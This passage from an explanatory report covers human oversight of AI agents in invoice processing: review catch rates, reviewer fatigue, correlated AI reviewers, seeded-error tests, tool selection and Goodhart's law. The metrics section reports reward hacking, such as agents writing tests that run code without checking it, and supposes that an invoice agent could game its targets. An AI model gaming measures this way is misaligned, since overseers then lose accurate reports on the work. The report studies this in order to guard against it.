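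That analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated it for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, so there is much less evidence for the second figure. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

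The combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, which fits the idea of sending clerks only some of the invoices. Vaccaro and colleagues consider this a hypothesis to test, because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

None of these averages can predict how much a clerk's review will improve an invoice agent's payments, so the wholesaler has to compare the payments before and after review. If clerks correct 140 of the 200 monthly errors but wrongly change 30 correct payments, and those mistakes also cost £300 each, review prevents £42,000 of losses and causes £9,000. The catch rate doesn't include the losses that review causes.

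### Whether reviewing wears reviewers down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewers get worse at the job by doing it. Reviewing takes expert knowledge, awareness of what the system is doing and critical judgement. People keep these abilities by doing the underlying work, which the agent now does for them. For example, a clerk who hasn't entered an invoice for a year may forget which supplier always bills before it delivers. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar "irony of automation", in which the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

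The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward agents for confident, easy-to-skim summaries, which make later reviewers even less careful. The paper presents this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine gives people something to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong or trusted too much, and that no interface can prevent exhaustion. Their evidence for a lasting decline is weaker than their evidence for lapses of attention,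 because much of it comes from self-reports and early studies of other work, such as essay writing. People can also get better at reviewing, at least over an hour or two, as they did during Dissanayake and colleagues' sessions.

Others reply that oversight should be selective and better supported. Dissanayake and colleagues say that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating work. They argue that people need help recognising when the evidence they have can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. For instance, a passed check could come with a list of the requirements it didn't test.

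Mitchell and colleagues also want to reserve people's attention for decisions that need human judgement, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. They would add breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. Selective review alone does nothing to preserve skills, so the wholesaler might have its clerks process 200 invoices a month entirely by hand. At four minutes each, this would take about 13 hours and cost £400. If the agent processed the same invoices separately, the wholesaler could also compare the two sets of payments and learn something about how often the clerks and the agent make errors.

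### A second AI system as reviewer

Anthropic's figures of 13.6% and 89% are a reason to consider having a second AI system do the checking. The best evidence on whether different AI systems catch the same errors comes from another field, academic peer review. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had 11 AI systems or settings review them. The best caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93.

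All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence. An AI reviewer might similarly fail to flag an invoice that has no delivery note. The wholesaler can catch that case more reliably by having the payment system block any payment without a delivery note.

The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, but some were never checked for validity. If each false alarm takes one of the wholesaler's clerks two minutes, 1,000 a month would take 33 hours and cost £1,000.

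Adding reviewers helps only if they miss different errors, and AI models often miss the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this is especially true of accurate models and of models from the same developer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In its own tests, two reviews by the same model shared 52% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. A model from another developer is therefore the better choice, but it won't be fully independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models tended to make mistakes in the same places, so even a different type of system may not be fully independent.

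Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put a number on the loss. They studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent judges is

number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

which gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5. If all ten approve a payment, the wholesaler has roughly the evidence of three or four separate opinions.

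An AI reviewer and a clerk can also miss the same errors. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 80% of the wholesaler's 200 errors and clerks who check every invoice catch 70%. If their misses are unrelated, 200 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 12 errors get past both. If the clerks miss everything the AI reviewer misses, 40 errors get past both. A convincing forgery might fool both, and a clerk who sees "checked by AI" beside a payment may trust the AI reviewer as readily as the first AI. The wholesaler should have the AI reviewer and the clerks check the same set of known errors without seeing each other's verdicts, and count how many both miss.

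Instructions can also change how much an AI reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one reviewer looked up more figures in company accounts when the researchers told it the error rate was higher. The wholesaler should therefore give the reviewer the same instructions in tests and in daily use.

As with the ranking, clerks need to check some invoices that the AI reviewer doesn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the difference this makes for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When AI flagged only 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did so by combining this with ordinary review. With perfect flagging, the numbers were 21 and 27. The simulation assumed that staff corrected 80% of the real errors they saw, so it can't show how many they would correct in practice.

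### How to run a seeded-error test

AI companies already test their automatic monitors by planting failures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a safety organisation, did this for Anthropic and OpenAI, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. A wholesaler can test its clerks with far simpler means:

1. Choose where the errors enter. To measure the clerks' catch rate, add them after the ranking has selected the invoices for review. Adding them earlier would test the ranking as well.
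2. Copy the agent's real mistakes, in roughly the proportions in which they occur, and include missing documents. Change every related document so that the case makes sense.
3. Ask an experienced colleague who won't take part to pick out the planted cases. If the colleague can do so from an odd invoice number or a different font, make them again.
4. Set the payment system to block every seeded payment even if a clerk approves it, and try the block with a dummy account first.
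5. Tell the clerks that tests take place, why, and who sees the results, but not when or how many.
6. Spread the errors over the month, over all the clerks and over different times of day.
7. Count the errors that clerks caught, then show the clerks what they missed.

Realistic errors are hard to create. AI models found the errors in Litvak's first set so easily that he couldn't use it to tell the models apart, so he added subtler errors, including deletions. He still doesn't know how closely the final set resembles the errors in real papers. The wholesaler has an advantage because it can copy mistakes from its own records. But it can copy only the mistakes that someone has found, and the ones everyone has missed may be the hardest to catch.

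The wholesaler also has to decide beforehand what counts as a catch. If a clerk rejects an invoice because the scan is blurred and never notices the wrong bank account, the error goes no further, but the clerk hasn't caught it. The clerk's stated reason for the rejection should show whether they noticed the error.

The test needs other safeguards besides blocking the payment. A clerk who notices changed bank details may phone the real supplier, who will be alarmed to hear about them, so someone outside the accounts team should hold the list of seeded errors and be able to explain at once. That person also has to remove the seeded invoices from the accounts and mark them in the audit record, or an auditor may later mistake one for attempted fraud. If any seeded payment gets past the block, the test has to stop until the wholesaler finds out why.

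Testing staff at unannounced times is a form of surveillance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that managers may reuse the results to judge performance, and that people may start working to improve their scores. The paper suggests responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. The wholesaler could promise to report results only for the whole team. If clerks expect punishment, they may reject every doubtful invoice, which would raise the catch rate but delay hundreds of correct payments.

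The number of seeded errors also needs a limit. Seeding 50 errors among 10,000 invoices raises the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 2.5%, which clerks would hardly notice. In the selective queue of 2,000, where 150 proposals are already wrong, 50 more errors raise the share from 7.5% to nearly 10%. That might make clerks more alert than usual and slightly inflate the measured catch rate.

### What fifty seeded errors can show

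Suppose the wholesaler plants 50 errors in a month when clerks review every invoice, and another 50 in a month when they review only the riskiest 2,000. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula for remaining errors and the assumption that the selective queue contains 75% of all errors.

| | Every invoice | Riskiest 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Catch rate | 70% | 90% |
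| 95% interval for the catch rate | About 56% to 81% | About 79% to 96% |
| Errors left a month | 60, or about 38 to 88 | 65, or about 56 to 82 |

The interval shows how much the result could have varied by chance. With only 50 errors, clerks whose true catch rate is 80% could easily catch 36 one month and 44 the next. For the selective review, a catch rate of 79% would leave 200 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.79), or about 82 errors, undetected, and a rate of 96% would leave about 56.

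The two intervals for the catch rate barely overlap, and a direct comparison suggests that clerks catch a larger share of the errors they see under selective review, by 4 to 35 percentage points. But selective review never shows them a quarter of the errors. It would leave 56 to 82 errors uncaught, which falls within the range of 38 to 88 for full review, so the test can't show which arrangement lets fewer errors through. Errors and staff time together would cost £18,800 to £26,600 a month under selective review and £21,400 to £36,400 under full review. Selective review looks cheaper, but these ranges also overlap, and they leave out the uncertainty about whether clerks would see 75% of the errors under selective review.

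To tell 60 remaining errors from 65, the wholesaler would need about 1,600 seeded errors under each arrangement, eight times the number of real errors in a month. A difference worth £1,500 doesn't justify that effort, so it makes more sense to choose one arrangement and keep testing it. If the catch rate stayed at 90% over six months, with 50 seeded errors a month, the interval would shrink to about 86% to 93%, or 61 to 71 remaining errors.

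This calculation treats the 50 results as independent. If one clerk handled 30 of the errors during a bad week, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval shows. Tiredness late in the day could have a similar effect, so the errors should be spread out.

A high average catch rate can also hide a low rate for the most expensive errors. Suppose eight of the 50 errors in the selective queue were changed bank accounts, and clerks caught five of those and 40 of the other 42. The overall catch rate would be 90%, but the rate for changed bank accounts would be 63%, with an interval from about 31% to 86%. Missing one changed account could send a whole payment to a fraudster. The wholesaler should plant more of these errors and calculate their catch rate separately. Meanwhile, it could require a phone call to the supplier's known number before any payment to a new account.

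### Why confidence, time and approvals are weak substitutes

Asking clerks how sure they are is much easier than planting errors, but their answers are a poor measure of what they missed. Participants in both laboratory studies were often confident when they were wrong, and the new interface in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study raised participants' confidence without helping them recognise more wrong answers. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was slightly more useful. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants rated themselves 4.1 out of 5 when they resolved a hidden mistake and 3.5 when they didn't. These ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's usual ratings, because some people rate themselves higher than others do.

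Review time is more informative. The same participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the mistake, so longer reviews wouldn't necessarily have caught more mistakes. On-screen activity was no better a guide. Participants who resolved a mistake spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. If the wholesaler sets a minimum of two minutes per invoice, some clerks will learn to leave the window open for two minutes without reading the invoice.

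The approval rate is the least informative of these measures, because it depends mainly on how often the agent is right. Of the wholesaler's 10,000 proposals, 9,800 are correct. Clerks who caught every error and rejected no correct proposals would approve 98%, and those who caught only half the errors would approve 99%. Clerks who rejected 200 proposals at random would also approve 98%, but would catch only about four of the 200 errors.

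## Choosing between candidate tools

Suppose the wholesaler has narrowed its search to three products. One is software that applies fixed rules, such as matching each invoice to an order number and price. Another is an AI agent that keeps a complete audit record and can export it. The third is an agent whose supplier claims it makes half as many wrong proposals, but it doesn't store its original proposals or the approver's name. The monthly figures are again assumptions.

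| | Fixed-rule software | Agent with a complete record | More accurate agent without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | £2,000 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Staff time | £15,000 (6,000 invoices by hand) | £2,000 (2,000 reviews) | £2,000 (2,000 reviews) |
| Uncaught errors | 40 | 65 | 32.5 on average |
| Cost of those errors | £12,000 | £19,500 | £9,750 |
| Total | £29,000 | £25,500 | £15,750 |

The fixed-rule software handles 4,000 invoices in standard layouts and leaves the awkward ones to clerks, who spend five minutes on each. Both agents use selective review with the good ranking, which lets through 32.5% of wrong proposals. The recorded agent makes 200 wrong proposals a month, and the more accurate one supposedly makes 100.

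### Weighted scores and required conditions

A buyer using a weighted score gives each tool points on each criterion, multiplies the points by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, calls such methods "compensatory" because a good result on one criterion can make up for a poor one on another. If the buyer sets a required condition instead, they reject any tool that fails it and compare the rest on cost and performance.

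The wholesaler could score cost from 0 for the dearest tool to 100 for the cheapest, and the record as either 0 or 100.

| | Cost score | Record score | Total with 60% on cost, 40% on record | Total with 55% on cost, 45% on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule software | 0 | 100 | 40 | 45 |
| Agent with a complete record | 26 | 100 | 56 | 60 |
| More accurate agent without one | 100 | 0 | 60 | 55 |

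Moving five percentage points of weight from cost to the record changes which tool wins, because any pair of weights implies a monetary value for the record. The most expensive and cheapest tools are £13,250 a month apart, so weighting cost at 60% and the record at 40% values the record at 40 ÷ 60 × £13,250, or about £8,800 a month. Weighting the record at 45% values it at about £10,800. The recorded agent costs £9,750 a month more than its rival, so it loses at 40% and wins at 45%. A manager who picks 40% because cost "matters a bit more" has valued the record at about £8,800 a month without realising it.

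Irrelevant candidates can also change the result. Adding a fourth tool that costs £40,000 a month stretches the cost scale and raises the recorded agent's cost score from 26 to 60. With 40% of the weight on the record, that agent now beats the more accurate one by 76 to 60, although neither has changed. The British government guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* addresses this with "swing weights", which reflect how much the gap between the best and worst candidates matters. Safety is important in a family car, but it should get little weight if all the cars on the list are about equally safe. The wholesaler would have to raise the weight on cost when the fourth tool widened the cost gap.

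The guidance also limits how officials may use scores. They first drop options that fail a minimum standard. They may then use scores to rank the rest of the long list, but they have to compare the shortlist by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. A wholesaler isn't bound by these rules, but the same order suits its decision well.

A weighted score is defensible when the company could tolerate a poor result on any of the criteria and correct it later, as when choosing between two invoice summarisers, one of which keeps a slightly less detailed log. A required condition makes more sense if the law mandates the evidence, if nobody could recreate it afterwards, or if one failure could do more damage than the company can bear. For an agent that prepares or releases payments, a record of approvals should be a required condition, because nobody can recreate a missing approval.

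One weakness of conditions is that a near miss counts as a complete failure. If a tool must keep logs for at least 16 months, one that keeps them for 15 fails just like one that keeps none. The Government Analysis Function tells practitioners not to set such limits more narrowly than necessary. Describing the need instead of the feature helps avoid excluding suitable tools. For example, a tool that deletes its logs after 30 days but exports them every night could meet the condition "We can produce the record of any payment from the last 16 months".

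### What the record costs

If the wholesaler requires a complete record, it excludes the more accurate agent and buys the recorded one, which is £3,500 a month cheaper than the fixed-rule software. The condition therefore costs £25,500 − £15,750 = £9,750 a month, or £117,000 a year. One way to justify this is as insurance, which pays off if

reduction in the monthly chance of a large loss × size of the loss > £9,750

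Averting a 1% monthly chance of losing £975,000 would exactly cover the cost. A loss of that size is conceivable, since it equals 650 average invoices, or a little more than one day's payments. A 1% monthly chance is harder to believe, because it comes to about 11% a year. Someone would also have to read the record in time to avert the whole loss. If the record averted only half the loss, the monthly chance would have to be 2%, or more than 20% a year, to cover the cost.

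Published loss figures aren't enough to choose between tools. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a data breach at $4.99 million, but that average covers only organisations that had a breach, so it doesn't measure how likely a breach is. A payment record would also prevent only part of that cost.

The record may recover its cost more easily by helping staff prevent ordinary errors. If they can use it to trace half of the 65 remaining errors to fixable causes, such as one supplier's odd layout, they save the same £9,750. A buyer who expects neither benefit could reasonably prefer the more accurate agent, provided it really is more accurate.

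This is hard to check without a record of what the agent proposed before clerks corrected it. If the agent makes 200 wrong proposals a month, its total cost is £25,500, the same as its rival's, and the wholesaler gains nothing by giving up the record. At 150 wrong proposals, the saving is £4,875. The wholesaler could record the proposals itself during a trial, but to have a good chance of telling an error rate of 1% from one of 2%, it would need to check about 2,300 invoices per agent, which would take about 77 hours per agent. An update after the trial could then change the error rate without anyone noticing.

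Before rejecting the agent, the wholesaler should ask what adding the record would cost. In TechTarget's *The AI agent governance gap*, David Baum, whose company sells software for governing agents, says some platforms include tools for observing an agent, others require an upgrade, and companies can run open-source logging software themselves. If a complete record cost £3,000 a month, the more accurate agent would meet the condition at a total of £18,750. The wholesaler could pay up to £9,750 for the record before the other agent became the better buy.

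### When fixed rules are enough

Software that follows fixed rules always gives the same output for the same input, and an auditor can trace the data and rule that produced it. IBM's *Why risk should determine your AI architecture* argues that companies should decide how much traceability a use needs before looking at suppliers. For high-risk uses, it recommends rule-based systems or models kept within strict bounds. The author works for IBM's consulting arm, which sells help with such decisions, but the wholesaler's figures give the argument some support.

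The recorded agent is £3,500 cheaper than the fixed-rule software if each error costs £300. The software leaves 25 fewer errors, so the two would cost the same at £440 an error, and the software would be cheaper above that. They would also cost the same if the software could process 1,400 more invoices without adding errors, perhaps because some large suppliers agreed to send theirs as structured data. The software also keeps clerks in practice, because they still enter thousands of invoices by hand.

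Rules can also fail badly, because a wrong rule repeats its mistake on every invoice it covers. The company therefore needs a record of each version of a rule and who changed it. IBM notes that most companies combine rule-based systems with agents. The wholesaler could use rules for the 4,000 standard invoices and an agent only for the rest.

### Narrowing the use

A tool that fails the conditions for one use may meet them for another. The more accurate agent could draft the payment figures without access to the payment system, and a clerk could then enter them in software that records who entered them. If that takes a minute per invoice, it adds £5,000 a month, bringing the total cost to £20,750, which is still less than the recorded agent's.

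As with the invoice summaries, this works only if clerks don't copy the agent's figures. If they checked every invoice properly and caught 70% of the errors, as assumed earlier for full review, the total would be about £28,000 and the saving would be gone. It may be better to confine the agent to small invoices from suppliers whose bank details haven't changed, because an unexplained mistake on one of these costs little.

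*Enterprise AI deployments slowed by security reviews* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a survey in which 81.6% of organisations had deployed AI in a reduced form because of security concerns, for example with less autonomy or less access to data. About 69% ran agents that could write to databases or trigger other software, but only 19.7% had deployed highly autonomous systems. The research firm behind the survey sees these restrictions as a compromise that stops companies getting full value from AI. It may be right about some of them, but the reported figures don't include any losses the restrictions prevented.

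### Delay

The same survey, EMA's *The State of AI Friction*, is the best evidence for the complaint that strict criteria hold up useful tools. It found that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects at 82.9% of the organisations. Lagonsin adds that more than two thirds of the delayed projects stalled for at least a month, and nearly 30% for at least four months. The survey covered only 152 IT and security leaders, and its publisher, Protegrity, sells data protection.

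A Grant Thornton survey of nearly 1,000 business leaders, reported by the Journal of Accountancy, found that 46% named governance or compliance barriers as a reason for AI's disappointing results, the most common reason given. That could mean too many controls or too few. Grant Thornton leans towards too few, saying companies have deployed AI faster than they have built the means to defend it.

If the wholesaler uses the fixed-rule software in the meantime, waiting four months for the recorded agent costs 4 × £3,500 = £14,000. The same wait for the more accurate agent costs £53,000, if the supplier's claim is true. A company should therefore do the quick checks first, such as comparing the log fields with its payment rules, because they can rule out a tool before a long security review starts.

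### Unapproved tools

Staff who can't get a tool approved may use one anyway, a practice known as shadow AI. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports on a Lenovo survey of 6,000 employees of large organisations, in which more than 70% used AI every week and up to a third did so without the IT department's oversight. In another survey, covered by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said these fully met their needs. Fortune (2025) describes an MIT study claiming that unofficial use often brings a better return than official projects.

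Bans on generative AI seem to be a poor remedy, although the evidence is less clear than it looks. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), a survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, found that 67% of AI users whose employer had banned generative AI reported conduct such as uploading company information to public tools or breaking AI policies, compared with 56% where the employer had a policy and 33% where it had no policy. But a ban creates a rule to break, and companies that already have a problem are more likely to impose one.

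Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, find that prohibition leaves risk close to its starting level. Their result comes from a model, not from observed companies:

remaining gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of seven technical controls in use)

The paper defines prohibition as a written ban with none of the seven controls, so the gap can't shrink. The finding therefore applies to written bans that no controls back up.

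Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking online services, reports more encouraging figures from its customers' traffic. Over a year, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, while the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. This suggests that people switch when they get a decent approved tool, though 9% used both kinds of account. Netskope also considers blocking effective, but its customers have the software to enforce a block, and Netskope profits from selling it.

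Agents make the problem worse because they can act as well as answer. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, point out that an agent on an employee's laptop has that employee's permissions, and that a home-made one may be a short script with no installer to find. In a test on a single workstation, about one in three of their detector's scans found an agent that ran only occasionally. If a clerk's private agent used the clerk's login to approve payments, the wholesaler's record would attribute the agent's decisions to the clerk.

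The wholesaler can't rely on finding every such agent, so the payment system should require something an agent can't supply, such as a touch on a physical security key. The wholesaler should also approve low-risk tools quickly and let staff report, without punishment, which tools they already use. If several clerks have been pasting invoices into the same chatbot, it should be one of the candidates.

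### Large suppliers and paperwork

Strict conditions may favour large suppliers, which can afford certificates, lawyers and compliance staff. A small company can still add the approver's name to a log, and may be more willing to do so for a single customer. Size does not guarantee a good record, as OpenAI's missing log entries showed. According to *Fairness Theatre* (2026), public bodies often lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems or negotiate with large technology firms, and suppliers cite trade secrets to avoid scrutiny. To be fair to small suppliers, the wholesaler should accept a successful demonstration instead of a certificate wherever the law allows.

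Questionnaires reward whoever writes the best answers. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied a form with 23 open questions that American public bodies send to AI suppliers, using 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who wrote or used them. Suppliers often treated the form as marketing or as a low-risk obligation, and many answers lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need. The coalition that runs the scheme mainly checked whether the forms were complete, not whether they were accurate.

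Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine supplier representatives, all from organisations with 200 people or fewer, so small companies can at least fill in such forms. The researchers still see the forms as a useful way to start a conversation, to be followed by tests or outside evaluation. The wholesaler could use the answers to plan its first meeting with a supplier, and approve the tool only once an outsider has reconstructed real payments from its record.

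## Testing in a pilot whether the tool serves the organisation's goals

Suppose the wholesaler has chosen the agent with the complete record and wants clerks to approve each payment the agent proposes. The wholesaler could reconstruct every payment and still lose money on the agent. Before using the agent for all 10,000 monthly invoices, it should therefore decide what the agent needs to achieve and run a pilot to find out whether it does. The FCA has criticised firms for building AI tools without a defined need, and nobody can tell whether such a tool has failed.

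### Turning the goal into measurements

The wholesaler wants to pay each supplier the correct amount, on time, at a lower cost than today.

| Step | For the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| State the result wanted | Correct payment, on time, at lower cost |
| Measure that result | Share of a random sample of invoices paid correctly and on time; total cost, including the licence and time spent on corrections |
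| Add harms that must not get worse | Supplier disputes per 100 invoices, money sent to wrong accounts, clerks' overtime |
| List the rules the tool must keep | The ten payment rules, checked on every payment |

The table leaves out the number of invoices each clerk processes because that number is only a proxy, a stand-in that is easier to count than the result itself. It rises when the agent saves clerks work, but also when clerks stop opening the orders.

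A single combined figure, such as the total cost divided by the number of invoices paid correctly and on time, can hide harm. If processing 10,000 invoices by hand costs £20,000 a month and 9,500 are paid correctly and on time, each of those payments costs £2.11. If the agent cuts the total cost to £16,500 but gets only 9,000 right, the figure falls to £1.83 even though another 500 invoices go wrong. The wholesaler should therefore set separate limits on harms before the pilot, along with its thresholds for wider use.

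Disputes are an imperfect measure too. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid, but one who gets £1,500 for £1,200 worth of cartons may keep quiet. Someone therefore has to compare a sample of payments with the orders and delivery notes, preferably without knowing which payments the agent handled.

### How a proxy fails

*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces the problem to Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

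For example, Amazon employees ran the company's AI tool on trivial tasks in 2026 to climb a leaderboard of token use, according to Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*. Tokens are the small units of text that language models process. Amazon had told staff that the ranking would not affect their performance reviews, but several said they worried that managers were watching it. According to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*, a group of employees had built the leaderboard informally, and Amazon shut it down. The company now tracks useful AI-generated code, The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* reports. In October it also told its engineers that using more tokens doesn't mean delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

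A measure can evidently become a target without any official reward. If the wholesaler put each clerk's invoice count on an office screen, some clerks would probably speed up, whatever their manager said.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which a proxy can fail, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. All four could happen in an accounts office:

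- **Regressional:** the proxy is only loosely related to the goal. The clerk with the highest count may simply have the suppliers with the shortest invoices.
- **Extremal:** the relationship breaks down at extreme values. A clerk who goes from 15 invoices an hour to 18 may have had fewer interruptions, but one who does 100 can't be reading them.
- **Causal:** the proxy and the goal share a cause, so pushing one does nothing for the other. Well-kept order files make payments both quick and correct, but hurrying the clerks won't tidy the files.
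- **Adversarial:** someone games the measure, for instance by entering one invoice as three.

How much damage this does depends on how far the measure can stray from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a simple model:

measure = goal + discrepancy

If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, in which very large ones are extremely rare, the paper finds only a weak form of the law. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the highest scores go with worse results. For example, if careful clerks process 12 to 18 invoices an hour and luck changes that by one or two, the top-ranked clerk is probably still good. But if a clerk can reach 60 by approving everything unread, the worst reviewer will rank first.

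Tools can also satisfy a proxy without serving the goal behind it. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a programming agent told to maximise test coverage, the share of the code that its tests run, can write tests that run every line without checking the logic. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a subtler case, in which an automatic scorer learns to favour length because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting answers by its scores then gives longer answers that are no better. An invoice agent told to keep the number of unpaid invoices low might similarly return difficult ones to suppliers with a query.

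### Evidence that activity and results diverge

The best evidence comes from programming, where software records each stage of the work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within twelve months, measured by the number of merged pull requests (accepted changes to shared code). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

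Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, a factor of 2.09. AI may not have caused all of that increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, their main estimate of the increase was a factor of 1.46. Estimates of the average effect of starting to use AI ranged from about 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

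The developers do not seem to have inflated the number of pull requests by splitting their work, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But monthly spending on one AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, which increased the tool's cost per pull request more than tenfold.

The company also changed how it checked the work, which a manager could not have seen from the number of merged pull requests alone. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that got an automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

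He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. For the average developer, those rates would mean that unmerged pull requests rose from about two a month to nearly seven. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that neither this share nor the merge rate measures defects, service failures or code that is hard to maintain. The merge rate is also harder to interpret once the company has changed who decides what to merge.

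Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of AI tools on finished products as well as on code. They used data on more than 100,000 developers and matched each AI user with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Using all three generations of AI tools raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by 180%, but the number of projects rose by only 50% and software releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps had generally increased, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. The data can't show whether many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet.

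The researchers' explanation is that people are still needed to review and release the software, so they become the bottleneck. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25, which means that extra output from the earlier stages is a poor substitute for human effort later on. If both kinds of work start at 1 and have equal weight, which is an assumption made here for illustration, this gives

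output = (½ × AI-assisted work⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

Raising AI-assisted work to 2.8 while human work stays at 1 increases output to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI-assisted work would raise it to at most 1.26. Similarly, an agent that proposes payments three times as fast will get few extra invoices paid if the clerks who approve them are already busy. The estimate is based on software work, though, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply to other work.

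*Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which used a different method, also found a modest effect on output. According to its data record, AI writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but has increased quarterly output, measured in online code contributions, by only 3.6%.

Business surveys suggest a similar gap outside programming. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people. Among companies with revenue above $1 billion, the share using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% in a year. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, the share who saw any effect of AI on their organisation's earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

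This doesn't show that the large companies' new agents earned nothing. The 37% covers companies of every size, and smaller companies had not increased their use of agents. It also measures only whether there was any effect, so it would stay the same if a company's gain grew from £1 million to £10 million. All these figures come from respondents' reports, not from company accounts.

### METR's trial and why it became hard to repeat

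People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In early 2025, METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing which tasks they did with AI and which without. The developers expected AI to speed them up, as Fortune reports, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval 2% to 39%). On average, their estimates of AI's effect on their time were too favourable by 40 percentage points.

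That result is now mainly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. In the raw results, the returning developers took 18% less time and the new ones 4% less, but both intervals included zero. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger (METR, 2026).

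The trial ran into trouble because people didn't want to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while their agents were running, so nobody could say exactly how long a task had taken.

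Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate the benefit. In a separate survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers estimated a median threefold increase in speed from AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, depending on how the question was worded. AI makes some unimportant work so quick that people start doing it. A clerk might use an agent to produce a weekly chart of invoices by postcode that nobody needs and that would have taken a day to make by hand.

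### Designing the pilot

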